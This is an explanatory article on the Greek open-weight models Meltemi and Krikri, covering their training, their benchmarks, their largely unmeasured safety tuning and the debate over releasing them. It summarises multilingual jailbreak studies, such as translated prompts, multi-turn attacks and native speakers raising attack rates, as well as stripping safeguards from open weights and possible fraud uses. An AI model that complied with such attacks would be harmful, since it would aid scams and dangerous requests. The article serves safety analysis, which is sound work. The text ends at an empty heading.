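# The Greek language models Meltemi and Krikri in AI safety debates

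## What Meltemi and Krikri are and how they were built

Meltemi 7B and Llama-Krikri-8B (Krikri for short) are large language models for Greek, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The Institute for Language and Speech Processing (ILSP), a public research institute in Athens, released Meltemi in March 2024 and Krikri in February 2025. Meltemi is named after the dry north wind that blows over the Aegean in summer, and Krikri after the wild goat of Crete. "7B" and "8B" are the models' parameter counts in billions. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

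Meltemi and Krikri are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run or change them on their own machine. ILSP prefers the terms "open" or "open-source", which suggest that outsiders can also inspect how the models were made. They can do so only in part. *Meltemi* (Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first model, points out that the training text of Mistral 7B, the French model on which Meltemi was built, is unpublished.

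ILSP, the public institute behind Meltemi and Krikri, is part of the Athena Research Center. Besides language models, it works on speech recognition, archaeology and the digital restoration of old textiles, among other things. ILSP's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists 140 people, 27 of them researchers, and 57 active projects. Regular public funding provides 17% of the institute's income. The other 83%, about €5.3 million, comes from competitive funding, about three quarters of which is EU research grants.

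### Starting from someone else's model

A base model can only predict the next word of a text, and it needs further training before it can answer questions as an assistant. Continual pretraining trains a finished base model further on a large new body of text, here mostly Greek. In *Training the Greek LLM Meltemi*, ILSP's director, Katsouros (2025), gives cost as the main reason for this choice, since training a model from scratch takes far more computing and data. Continual pretraining can also give a better result, because abilities that the base model acquired in English carry over. Teams working on German, Japanese and Bulgarian had used the same method.

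ILSP built Meltemi on Mistral 7B, which performed well at the time and had a licence that allowed commercial use. It built Krikri on Llama 3.1-8B, from the American company Meta. In their *Krikri* paper, Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) found that the Llama model struggled to produce coherent Greek, and inferred that Greek made up only a tiny part of its training text.

| | Meltemi 7B (v1.5) | Krikri 8B |
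|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
| Training text | 54.5 billion tokens | 91 billion tokens, 110 billion with repeats |
| Greek share before repeats | 79.5% | 62.3% |
| Tokens per Greek word, before and after | 6.80 and 1.52 | 2.73 and 1.65 |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | about 128,000 tokens |
| Chips for the main training | 8 Nvidia H100 | 16 Nvidia H200 |
| Time for the main training | about 17 days | about 50 days |

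### How the conversion works

For Meltemi, ILSP gathered Greek text from Wikipedia, EU law, parliamentary proceedings, university repositories and filtered web crawls. It dropped very short documents, pages from about 500 blacklisted addresses, and any document with two or more entries from a list of Greek bad words. It also removed near-duplicates, which it identified by dividing the number of distinct five-word sequences two documents share by the number that occur in either, with a cut-off of 0.8. For Krikri, the team added the Government Gazette, school books, open university textbooks and a good deal of Ancient Greek. It then repeated some material, such as legal, scientific and medical texts, to give it more weight.

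A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list. A model handles all text as a sequence of tokens, and each one takes computing time, both in training and in use. Mistral's list of 32,000 tokens contained almost no useful pieces of Greek words, so its tokenizer cut Greek nearly letter by letter, at 6.80 tokens per word against 1.49 for English. ILSP extended the list to 61,362 tokens, which lowered the Greek figure to 1.52. As a result, the 8,192 tokens that fit into the model at once hold roughly 5,400 Greek words instead of 1,200. Llama's original tokenizer needed only 2.73 tokens per Greek word. ILSP added 20,992 tokens to it, including 4,000 for legal language and 492 for Ancient Greek.

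The model represents each token with an embedding, a long row of numbers, and the new tokens had none at first. ILSP gave each one the average of the embeddings of the fragments into which the old tokenizer would have split it. Katsouros describes a different method for Meltemi, in which the starting values were drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to the old embeddings. ILSP may have changed the method between versions. The team then trained only the new tokens' weights and froze all the others, so that the crude starting values would not cause large changes in the rest of the network. This stage used about 3.75 billion tokens for Meltemi and 5 billion for Krikri.

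ILSP then unfroze all the parameters and trained the whole model. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as its parameters shift to fit the new data, in this case Greek. The usual remedy is to mix in some data of the kind the model was trained on before. About a fifth of Meltemi's corpus is English, and another 1.2% is the same text in both Greek and English. Krikri's mix adds mathematics and computer code. The Krikri team also controlled the order of the data, starting with more English and moving towards Greek, with short "replay" segments of English or code along the way.

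Meltemi's main run took 24,800 steps of 4.5 million tokens each, or about two passes through the corpus. Katsouros says the whole effort took 25 days, including about eight days of experiments and failed runs, and used around 2,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Eight H100 chips at their rated 700 watts would use that much in 17 days, so the figure probably leaves out cooling and the rest of the server. Krikri's training used about the same number of tokens but roughly six times as many chip-days, probably in large part because ILSP trained it on much longer passages.

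Both runs took place on Amazon's cloud, which ILSP accessed through GRNET, the Greek research network. Katsouros says that rented machines become available on a fixed date and the code has to work that day. Since the team could not test every choice, it based most of its decisions on intuition and the published literature.

With Krikri, ILSP inserted one more stage, a short "annealing" pass on 3.5 billion tokens of its best text, plus 189 million tokens of questions, reasoning and answers that stronger models had written from selected documents. Roussis and colleagues measured the average test score after each step:

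| Stage | Greek tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B as Meta released it | 48.7% | 66.2% |
| After continual pretraining | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| After annealing on selected text only | 58.0% | 63.4% |
| After annealing with the synthetic questions added | 59.5% | 67.0% |

The mixed corpus did not prevent forgetting by itself, and English benchmark scores fell by four points. Adding a set of synthetic questions less than 0.2% the size of the main corpus restored them. Some of this recovery may reflect practice with the format, since the benchmarks also consist of questions and answers.

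The last step turns the base model into an assistant. For Meltemi, ILSP used 97,072 preference triplets, each a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and trained the model towards the better one. Most were machine translations of English sets, and training took two days on four ordinary workstation graphics cards. Krikri's last step used much more data. ILSP first trained it to imitate good answers, using about 857,000 example pairs and then another 638,000, and then trained it on about 92,000 preference triplets. Google's Gemma 2 27B generated part of the Greek material. Safety examples were a small part of the data in this step for both models.

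### Results and limits

ILSP tests its base models on six Greek multiple-choice sets covering school science, common sense, general knowledge, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension and medicine. Meltemi v1.5 averaged 52.9% on these sets. Mistral 7B averaged 33.2%, which is not far above guessing, since most of the questions have four options. In English, Meltemi averaged 54.4%, down from Mistral's 60.4%.

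Krikri's base model averages 59.5% on six Greek test sets, compared with 48.7% for Llama. Four of the sets are machine translations from English, some with later corrections, and a model can do well on translated Greek without knowing much about Greece. The medical set, however, comes from past exams of the Greek body that recognises foreign degrees. Krikri made its largest gain there, from 33.4% to 53.8%, so the improvement is not just an artefact of translation, though the extra weight on medical texts in training must have helped.

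In another comparison in the Krikri paper, Meltemi v1.5 averages 47.9% on six test sets, slightly below Llama 3.1-8B, a general model that Meta released in the same summer of 2024 with no Greek project behind it. A national model adapted from the previous year's base can thus lose its lead as soon as the next base appears. Meltemi's score on the same six sets was five points higher in its own paper, so ILSP's test set-up must have changed between the two papers, and only scores from the same paper are comparable.

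As an assistant, Krikri did best at following exact instructions, such as answering in more than 400 words. On the Greek version of IFEval, which tests such instructions, it scored 67.5%, ahead of Llama 3.1-8B at 45.8%, Meltemi at 32.7% and Gemma 2 27B, which is more than three times its size, at 63.2%. On harder open-ended Greek prompts, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4o mini. Krikri won 31.8% of its comparisons and Llama 3.1-8B won 4.0%. Roussis and colleagues warn that a judge model tends to give higher scores to models trained on its own output, which probably helped GPT-4o mini here.

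Krikri's English results are mixed. Its average on a public leaderboard was slightly higher than Llama's, 24.2% to 23.8%. It scored over eleven points higher on following instructions, but about five points lower on a test of advanced knowledge and nearly four lower on mathematics. The team also acknowledges that Krikri reasons less well than larger and commercial models and is more likely to hallucinate, that is, to state falsehoods fluently, but gives no figure for this.

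### Versions, licences and mentions in safety writing

The name Meltemi covers two versions, which are easy to confuse. ILSP's *Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct-v1.5*, the model card for a later Krikri version, dates Meltemi to 26 March 2024. That date refers to version 1, because Athena Research Center's *Athena proudly announces the launch of Meltemi!* (2024), published two days later, gives the corpus as 28.5 billion tokens, while version 1.5 had 43.4 billion tokens of Greek alone. The files in ILSP's *Meltemi-7B-v1.5* went online around July 2024, and by 2 August an outside user, mradermacher, was offering copies converted for home computers in *Meltemi-7B-v1.5-GGUF*. ILSP's model list on the hosting site Hugging Face shows 17 September 2024 beside version 1, but that is when the entry was last updated.

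The newer chat version of Meltemi raised its Greek average from 46.8% to 54.6%, according to ILSP's *Meltemi 7B Instruct v1.5*, but on the same model card ILSP now recommends using Krikri instead. Krikri's own v1.5 is better at Greek conversation but worse at following instructions (61.2% on the Greek test, down from 67.5%). In 2025 ILSP also produced Krikri Chat and a "Thinking Preview" that writes out its reasoning in Greek before answering. *VOX-KRIKRI* (2025) describes a speech version that joins Krikri to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and was trained on about 3,300 hours of audio. ILSP now has a private competitor in KIEFER, whose Greek model is more than three times Krikri's size, according to Naftemporiki's *Tech firm KIEFER launches Greek language 27 billion parameter AI model*.

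Each model has the same licence as its base model. Meltemi is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as Mistral 7B was. Krikri is released under Meta's own Llama 3.1 Community License, according to ILSP's launch notice, *Celebrating International Greek Language Day* (2025). ILSP's annual report describes Krikri's licence as "permissive open-source", which obscures the difference between the two licences.

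AI safety researchers seem to have paid the models almost no attention. Searches have found no safety work that discusses either model at length, though they could easily have missed a passing mention. The closest thing to it is a governance report, the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which covers AI in the public sector and includes both models among some 200 examples. The OECD calls them "promising steps" towards bringing Greek language and culture into AI applications. In the passage that ILSP reprints, it praises open access and collaboration but does not mention risk.

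## Safety training and safety testing in Greek

Refusals come mainly from safety tuning, a stage after base training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or handle them with care. A base model hasn't had this tuning, so if asked how to make a weapon, it continues the text in whatever way its training makes likely, which may be an answer. ILSP started from base models, so Meltemi and Krikri inherited none of the safety tuning that Mistral and Meta gave their own chat versions. Some of that kind of tuning's effects may have reached Krikri indirectly, since Google's chat model Gemma 2 27B wrote part of Krikri's Greek training answers. Otherwise, both models rely mainly on whatever safeguards ILSP added.

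*LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) gives an idea of how much this stage can do. It scored a very small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, before and after its training as an assistant. These are the safety scores, out of 100, for questions about cybercrime:

| | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.9 | 29.3 | 34.6 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Assistant | 81.0 | 95.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 75.5 |

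English started as the least safe of the five languages and ended as the safest, and the same happened with questions about injury and kidnapping. Presumably few of the safety examples were in German or Italian, yet safety improved considerably in both, so refusals carry over between languages, though not fully. Model size probably helps, since Meta's Llama 3.3 70B assistant scored above 98 on the cybercrime questions in all five languages.

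### Two recipes

Both Greek models learned to refuse partly from preference triplets. In a safety triplet, the prompt is a harmful request, the better answer declines it or offers safe help, and the worse answer complies. Meltemi was trained with ORPO, which combines learning from the triplets and learning to imitate good answers in a single step. Krikri learned to imitate good answers first and was then trained on triplets with DPO, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its state after the first stage. The Krikri team also corrected for DPO's tendency to favour long answers, which may matter for safety because refusals are usually short.

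| | Meltemi 7B (v1.5) | Krikri 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference triplets | 97,072 | 92,394 |
| Share in Greek | 92%, mostly machine-translated | 51%, partly translated |
| Hand-written safety examples | about 100, in Greek | some, number not given |
| Safety examples before the preference step | not described | yes, repeated for extra weight |
| Safety scores in the model's paper | none | none |

For Meltemi, Katsouros lists machine translations of existing English safety instructions and about 100 that the team wrote in Greek, or roughly one hand-written example for every thousand triplets. Voukoutis and colleagues say they took special care to remove toxic content for the chat model, but the only such filter they describe is the list of Greek bad words, which they applied to the pretraining documents. A word list removes obscene pages but not a text on poisons written in neutral language,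 and it cannot train a model to refuse harmful requests.

Roussis and colleagues put more work into Krikri's safety training. They drew on WildGuard, an English safety dataset, and used hand-made safety examples in both the imitation stage and the preference stage. Some of the preference examples deal with "Greek-specific safety concerns and sensitivities", which the team does not list. For much of the other data, the team used a reward model, a program that grades answers, to choose between candidate answers. They picked this model for its accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which is in English. ILSP has published no figure for how well it grades refusals in Greek.

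### What translated safety data can miss

Safety data translated from English still reflects the situations its writers had in mind. An answer written for a suicidal American may give a helpline number that does not work in Greece, and a word-for-word translation would keep that number. Greek insults, local conspiracy theories and Greece's disputes with neighbouring countries rarely appear in English safety data, so translating it does little to cover them. Krikri's hand-made examples address this problem, though nobody outside ILSP can tell how much of it they cover.

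Greeks also write in ways that a translation program does not produce. Many use Greeklish, Greek in Latin letters, in informal messages, and technical instructions often mix English terms into Greek sentences. *GreekAgent Safety*, an undated proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, would test whether these ways of writing affect how often AI agents break restrictions. Agents are models that act through tools such as email. The applicants, Alexandros Karampikas and Giannis Agathos, want to write 100 to 120 scenarios by hand in English, standard Greek, Greeklish and a Greek-English mix, with restrictions such as not deleting files without approval. They ask for $17,500, say this is their first safety project, and think they will most likely find no difference between the versions. The proposal contains no results so far.

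Translated answers can also be clumsy, and a model trained on them will pick up the clumsiness. To address this, the Krikri team had a model answer the translated prompts afresh in Greek, and built some of its triplets by contrasting these new answers with the translated ones. This should improve the style of refusals, but it adds no Greek content to the requests.

### The tests so far

Roussis and colleagues write that the preference step "significantly improved response quality, safety, and helpfulness", but they give no safety figure. They also state that "we have not performed a systematic evaluation against LLM risks", and name discrimination, hate speech, dangerous information and misinformation among the risks they left out. They did review answers by hand, as did the Meltemi team, which according to Katsouros checked replies about illegal substances, bombs, self-harm, explicit content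 and inappropriate jokes. Manual review will catch gross failures but does not produce a failure rate, so there is no way to say whether Krikri is safer than Meltemi, or whether either is safer than the Llama or Mistral chat models.

The later version, Krikri 1.5, has the same gap. On its model card, ILSP reports scores for following instructions and conversation in Greek and English, but none for safety. The extra training changed how the model converses and follows instructions, so it may also refuse more or less often than before.

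*AttaQ Greek* (Giannoutsou and Prokopidis, 2025) can be used to test the safety of models in Greek. It contains hand-corrected translations of 1,402 questions from AttaQ, an English set of questions that a model should not answer. Users must share contact details to get access. Roussis and colleagues had promised to promote Greek-language resources for evaluating risks, and this is one. A copy of the dataset's page shows seven downloads in a month. The page gives no model scores, and a search found none elsewhere. By contrast, *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge built from native Greek material, was published with results for more than 80 models.

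AttaQ Greek has the same weakness as translated training data, because its questions come from the English-speaking world. A model tuned on translated English safety datasets might do well on translated English questions and still fail on questions originally written in Greek.

Kyriazi and Prokopidis (2026), in *Empathy in Greek Exam-Related Support Conversations*, studied a situation closer to ordinary use. They collected problems and forum posts, originally in Greek, from teenagers preparing for the Panhellenic exams, which decide university entrance. They gave these messages to one Greek-focused model and two multilingual ones, assigned each model a role, and compared the replies on understanding, empathy, reasoning and harm, meaning worsening the stress or giving inappropriate advice. The posts and replies form a dataset called GEAR.

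GEAR covers a kind of failure that AttaQ cannot detect. A chatbot that refuses to answer a frightened 17-year-old may do harm, but a test that counts refusals would reward it. The setting is also realistic, as ILSP's annual report says it completed trials of AI assistants for teachers and students in schools in Greece, Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden in 2025. However, Prokopidis helped develop both Meltemi and Krikri and also co-wrote AttaQ Greek. The little safety testing that exists in Greek comes largely from people who build the models, and testing by outsiders would be more convincing.

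### Evidence from other languages

Since there are no Greek scores, the usual argument is that safety tuning, which is mostly in English, weakens in other languages and so is probably weak in Greek. This argument starts from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which began with 15 harmful English prompts and tried them on ChatGPT in a range of languages. It sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that most developers use for training. GPT-4 classified the replies as safe, unsafe or invalid, working from English translations.

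The "invalid" class matters for small models because a model with poor Greek may reply to a harmful question with nonsense, which is harmless but isn't a refusal. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same three classes for 74 languages. For each language, it divides the number of harmful questions a model answers by the number asked, which would be a sensible measure for Krikri too.

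More recent results for translation alone are less alarming. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. With single translated questions, only DeepSeek gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. English had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant, and only 47 questions passed the check on translation quality. Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with 83% for Kiswahili in the 2023 study. That figure seems to come from a part of the study that added a jailbreak instruction to each question, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

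Attack success rates were much higher in conversations of several messages: 53% to 84% in English, depending on the model, 60% to 78% in Afrikaans and 42% to 71% in Kiswahili. The rates were lower in isiZulu and isiXhosa, but the models also produced more gibberish in those languages. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality determines how often an attack succeeds. When native speakers replaced the translation program, the rate rose by 20 percentage points in Afrikaans and by 12 to 13 in isiZulu and isiXhosa. But it also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. Much of the gain must therefore come from people adapting to the model's replies. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, which puts them well behind those of late 2026 but closer in age to Krikri.

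Some researchers have started to write test questions directly in the language being tested. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains 5,717 Kazakh prompts in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of them, ranging from 5.5% to 53.8% across eleven categories. It is hard to infer a failure rate from this figure, because a careful answer to a worried child also counts as a non-refusal. An earlier set, Qorǵau (2025), covers Kazakh and Russian. *Schützen* (2026) covers Bulgarian and German. Bulgarian may be the closest parallel to Greek, because Bulgaria is a neighbouring EU country with its own national model, BgGPT.

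### The Korean exception

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a large study by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, found the opposite of the usual pattern. It tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks about subjects such as weapons, political violence and crime, each in English and Korean. For 670 of the tasks, the researchers also varied the setting, replacing American institutions and places with Korean ones, to separate the effect of the language from that of the local content.

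Each answer received a risk score, which was zero for a refusal. For any other answer, it was the share of a list of harmful elements that the answer contained, with the more dangerous elements counting up to three times as much. A model's score was its average over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. On tasks without local content, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. Changing the language lowered scores by about 10 points on average, and changing the setting to Korea lowered them by about 4 more.

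A good part of this turned out to come from the prompts. The testers had refined them over many rounds against American models, and translation seems to have blunted them. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with plain requests of one or two sentences and counted how often the models complied:

| Models | Compliance in Korean compared with English |
|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.5 points lower on average |
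| Five general open-weight models | 6.0 points higher on average |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | 15.0 points lower |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | 7.1 points lower |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | almost no difference |

The older finding therefore holds for open-weight models, including those from Meta and Mistral, at least for plain requests. The closed models were more careful in Korean, but part of this was general caution, since models also refused harmless questions more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often.

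### From these languages to Greek

Most of the languages with alarming results have far less text available than Greek. Marx and Dunaiski follow the 2023 study in calling a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Afrikaans and Kiswahili are at 0.0095%, and isiXhosa is at 0.0007%. Greek makes up roughly 0.5%, which makes it a medium-resource language like Korean. ILSP's *Towards an OSS LLM* (2023) reports 190 gigabytes of Greek text in C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl.

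Greek institutions tend to describe the language as having fewer resources than this. Athena RC (2024) called it "low-resourced" when it launched Meltemi, and Pavlopoulos, Bakagianni and colleagues (2025) used the milder "lesser-resourced" in the title of *Open or Closed LLM for Lesser-Resourced Languages?* Both terms are fair if they refer to test sets and training data for particular tasks, which are scarce, but they do not justify applying the Kiswahili or isiZulu results to Greek. The African, Korean and Kazakh tests did not include Greek. The 2024 study of 74 languages may have included it, but a ChatGPT score from that time would be weak evidence about Krikri.

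Another problem with the analogy is that resource classes describe how much of a language a general model was trained on, and Krikri was trained on a great deal of Greek. Athena RC presents this as a safety advantage, because local models give communities control over developing safe models. A model that understands Greek well should recognise a harmful request that a weaker model would misread, but it will also write a better answer if it fails to refuse. Krikri beats the Llama chat model by a wide margin on open-ended Greek prompts, and there is no reason to think this advantage is limited to harmless prompts.

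The Korean risk score shows the trade-off because it multiplies the share of requests that a model answers by the average harmfulness of those answers. Suppose a general model answers 20% of harmful Greek requests, and its clumsy answers contain a fifth of the harmful elements, giving it a score of 4. If a Greek specialist's answers contain two fifths, it must answer only 10% of the requests to get the same score. Training on Greek text makes the specialist's answers more harmful, and only the safety data can offset this by lowering the share of requests it answers.

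Results from the four Korean-specialist models suggest that this is possible, since none was clearly more compliant in Korean than in English when the requests were plain. They were not especially safe overall, though. On the prompts that testers had refined against American models, HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE still had notably higher risk scores than Claude or GPT-5.2. All four come from companies that can probably spend more on safety data than a public institute can.

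I would guess that Krikri refuses only somewhat less reliably in Greek than in English, because half of its triplets are Greek.

To check this, researchers could ask Meltemi, Krikri and the Llama chat model the 1,402 AttaQ questions in both Greek and the original English. A single graphics card could generate the 8,412 answers in an afternoon. Grading them would take longer, because someone who reads Greek would have to verify at least a sample by hand.

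## Whether a public institute should release such a model

The argument against releasing a model like Krikri comes from general work on open-weight models, since nobody seems to have made it about the Greek ones. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can remove the safety tuning. The developer also cannot see how people use their copies, so it cannot notice misuse or cut off the person responsible. So if a model could help someone do serious harm, its developer should offer it only through a service it controls.

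Within weeks of the release of Meltemi 1.5, an outside user was offering converted copies, which ILSP cannot now withdraw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems. One person can strip a model's safeguards and pass the result on to thousands of others. A corrected version helps only the users who choose to install it. Further training on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. This last problem matters for Krikri because ILSP wants others to adapt it, and researchers have already turned it into Plutus-8B, a model for Greek finance.

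But all of this is equally true of a model too weak to hurt anyone, so the argument depends on how much harm the model makes possible.

### Tests of small open models

Some evidence comes from *The Safety Divide*, a study of 17 open-weight models by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. Its researchers wrote ten prompts and put each one to every model ten times, which gave 1,700 answers. They measured how often the models refused, how often they answered with a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only", and how often the answers contained harmful content.

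Models gave harmful answers 68% of the time when asked about untraceable "ghost guns" and silencers, 44% when asked for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, and 14% when asked for Holocaust denial. No model refused a prompt built on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of harmful answers among the open models, at 5%. Among OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4o had a rate of 0% and GPT-5 had 26%, so keeping a model closed does not guarantee a better score. ADL suggests that GPT-5 did worse partly because OpenAI designed it to give partial answers instead of refusing. Llama's result does not apply to Krikri, because ILSP built Krikri from the base model.

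ADL acknowledges that the study is exploratory. The researchers detected harmful content largely by searching for words such as "weapon" and "bomb", with some human review, so they probably counted some harmless answers as harmful. Nearly all the addresses that Google's Gemma-3 supplied were wrong. The researchers used the models as released, without removing any safety tuning, so the rates do not measure what a determined attacker could get. They also do not measure how much an attacker would gain, and a model that correctly lists synagogue addresses adds almost nothing to what is on any online map.

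### What Krikri adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, presents it as one way to judge open releases. For Krikri, the obvious comparison is Llama 3.1-8B, which anyone could download more than six months before Krikri came out.

Krikri's chat version is slightly weaker than Llama's on hard English tests. It scores 25.7 against 31.1 on MMLU-Pro, which covers advanced knowledge in many subjects, and 7.05 against 8.72 on GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The leaderboard rescales scores so that guessing earns zero, so both models do only slightly better than guessing on GPQA. Krikri writes better English answers, winning 35.1% of its comparisons on open-ended prompts, while Llama won 19.7% of its own. But someone who wants help with a weapon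 needs knowledge more than good writing, and Krikri has no more knowledge than Llama.

What Krikri adds is fluent Greek, so its marginal risk lies mostly in fraud and propaganda aimed at Greeks. A swindler could use it to write to pensioners in their bank's name, with no company watching and no reliable hidden mark in the text. Llama 3.1-8B was bad at Greek, but other open models did much better when Roussis and colleagues compared their answers with GPT-4o mini's. All of them were public before Krikri:

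| Model | Parameters | Comparisons won in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4.0% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 8 billion | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 27.4% |
| Krikri | 8 billion | 31.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 32.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 billion | 40.1% |

A swindler who wanted good Greek from a private copy could use Gemma 2 27B, which did as well as Krikri and needs only a better graphics card. Among models small enough for an ordinary home computer, Krikri raised the win rate from 23.8% to 31.8%. That is a real improvement, but probably not an important one for criminals, who can rent a better card for a few euros an hour. Someone who sends the same message to 50,000 people has to write it only once and doesn't need a model to do so. A small, cheap model would help more with scams that need long conversations with many victims at once. ILSP has not tested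 how well Krikri writes scam messages or holds such conversations.

Writing propaganda also takes some knowledge of the country. On the Greek-specific subjects in *GreekMMLU*, such as history and traditions, Krikri's chat version scores 74.7%, ten points more than Llama 3.1-8B's chat version. But Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released two months before Krikri, scores 86.9%.

By 2026, general models had overtaken Krikri in Greek grammar as well. Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *MORFES*, tested whether models can produce the right forms of Greek nouns, adjectives and verbs. They chose mostly uncommon words, so that models could not rely on memorised forms, and counted a wrong accent as an error. Perros and colleagues work for KIEFER, ILSP's private competitor, which also gives scores on GreekMMLU in KIEFER's *Sophea-Genesis-1*, a model card:

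| Model | Correct Greek word forms | GreekMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Meltemi 7B | 9.4% | 63.7% |
| Krikri 8B | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 68.5% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| Sophea-Titan-1 27B (KIEFER) | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| Sophea-Genesis-1 27B (KIEFER) | 90.0% | 83.4% |

KIEFER benefits from a test that its own model wins, but it has no obvious reason to favor Gemma. The test focuses on rare words, so it probably understates how well Krikri would write a scam message, which uses common ones. When the models only had to choose among four forms, Krikri was right about 82% of the time, as often as Qwen3.6. Even so, anyone who wants to deceive Greeks with an open-weight model now has better options than Krikri.

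The usual objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Every developer can point to the model released just before its own, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that total risk can grow substantially even if each step looks acceptable. The objection is serious for leading developers but weak for ILSP, because Google and Alibaba would have released the same models without Krikri, and Greek fraudsters would have had good small models a few months later.

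### Far stronger open models

People who worry about open weights in 2026 mostly have in mind models much more capable than Krikri, which scored 7 on GPQA. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. On questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The top models on this test, some of them open-weight, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

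Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models near the frontier, so as not to burden the rest. They want stricter release thresholds for these models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls later. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so benefits from a narrow scope. Still, limiting the framework to models near the frontier makes sense. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take so much computing to run and modify that mainly well-funded groups could misuse them. Almost anyone can run Krikri, by contrast, but it offers little help with anything catastrophic.

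### The case for a public Greek model

Low risk alone does not justify spending public money on a model. Supporters argue that large developers neglect Greek because the market is small. A public institute can fill the gap cheaply by adapting an existing model. If the weights are stored on Greek servers, hospitals and ministries can keep their data in Greece, researchers can examine the model, and no foreign company can change the terms or switch it off.

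ILSP gives similar reasons. It wants Greek to have "a strong presence in the rapidly evolving AI landscape" and says its work strengthens Europe's "digital sovereignty". At the institute's 35th anniversary in November 2026, the development minister, Takis Theodorikakos, said that Greece "cannot be content with importing and using technologies that others create", according to Παπαδόπουλος (2026) in *Θεοδωρικάκος*. The digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, speaks of AI "with a Greek footprint and European standards" in the headline of the iNews item *Δ. Παπαστεργίου*.

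GreekMMLU is the best available check on the premise that Greek is neglected. It has 21,805 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, nearly all from Greek exams ranging from primary school to professional licences. GreekMMLU describes Greek as "rarely prioritized as a core language" in training data, but its results show that a model can still be very good at Greek. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.2% correctly and GPT-5.2 87.8%, and both did even better on Greek-specific subjects. Krikri's chat version scored 66.5%.

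Small general models have caught up too. Krikri's base model scored 63.33%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which is half its size and came out less than three months later, scored 63.44%. The tie hides some differences:

| Base models on GreekMMLU | Krikri 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 59.8% | 64.9% |
| Humanities | 68.9% | 57.8% |
| Greek-specific subjects | 68.7% | 65.0% |
| All subjects | 63.3% | 63.4% |
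| All subjects, after five worked examples | 70.9% | 67.1% |
| Greek-specific subjects, after five worked examples | 80.2% | 68.0% |

ILSP's training still gives Krikri an advantage on questions about Greece, and the advantage is large when the prompt includes examples of how to answer. Krikri's confidence also tracks its accuracy across subjects more closely than that of Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, which helps users judge when to distrust an answer. But the claim that Greek speakers would have no good model without a national one was weak by 2025 and is wrong now.

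Krikri's main training run took about 19,200 chip-hours (16 chips for 50 days). Renting the chips at $3 to $5 per chip-hour would cost roughly $60,000 to $100,000, not counting salaries and failed experiments. This is cheap for a public project because Krikri builds on Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained using 1.46 million chip-hours, about 76 times as many, and released for free.

Running Krikri locally protects privacy, since no text has to leave the building. The same is true of Gemma or Qwen on the same server, so this is an argument for open weights in general. Krikri's own advantage is that it is small enough, at about 16 gigabytes, to run on a good home graphics card. Researchers can also probe Krikri's behaviour, but they cannot trace all of it to its sources, because Meta has not published the training text of Llama, the model Krikri is built on.

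Independence is the weakest premise, because both Greek models depended on company base models and on Amazon's cloud. ILSP does have lasting access to Llama 3.1, since Meta cannot delete copies that others hold. This irreversibility, which troubles critics of open release, protects Greece here, but it does not guarantee a better base model next time.

### Pharos, Daedalus and European cooperation

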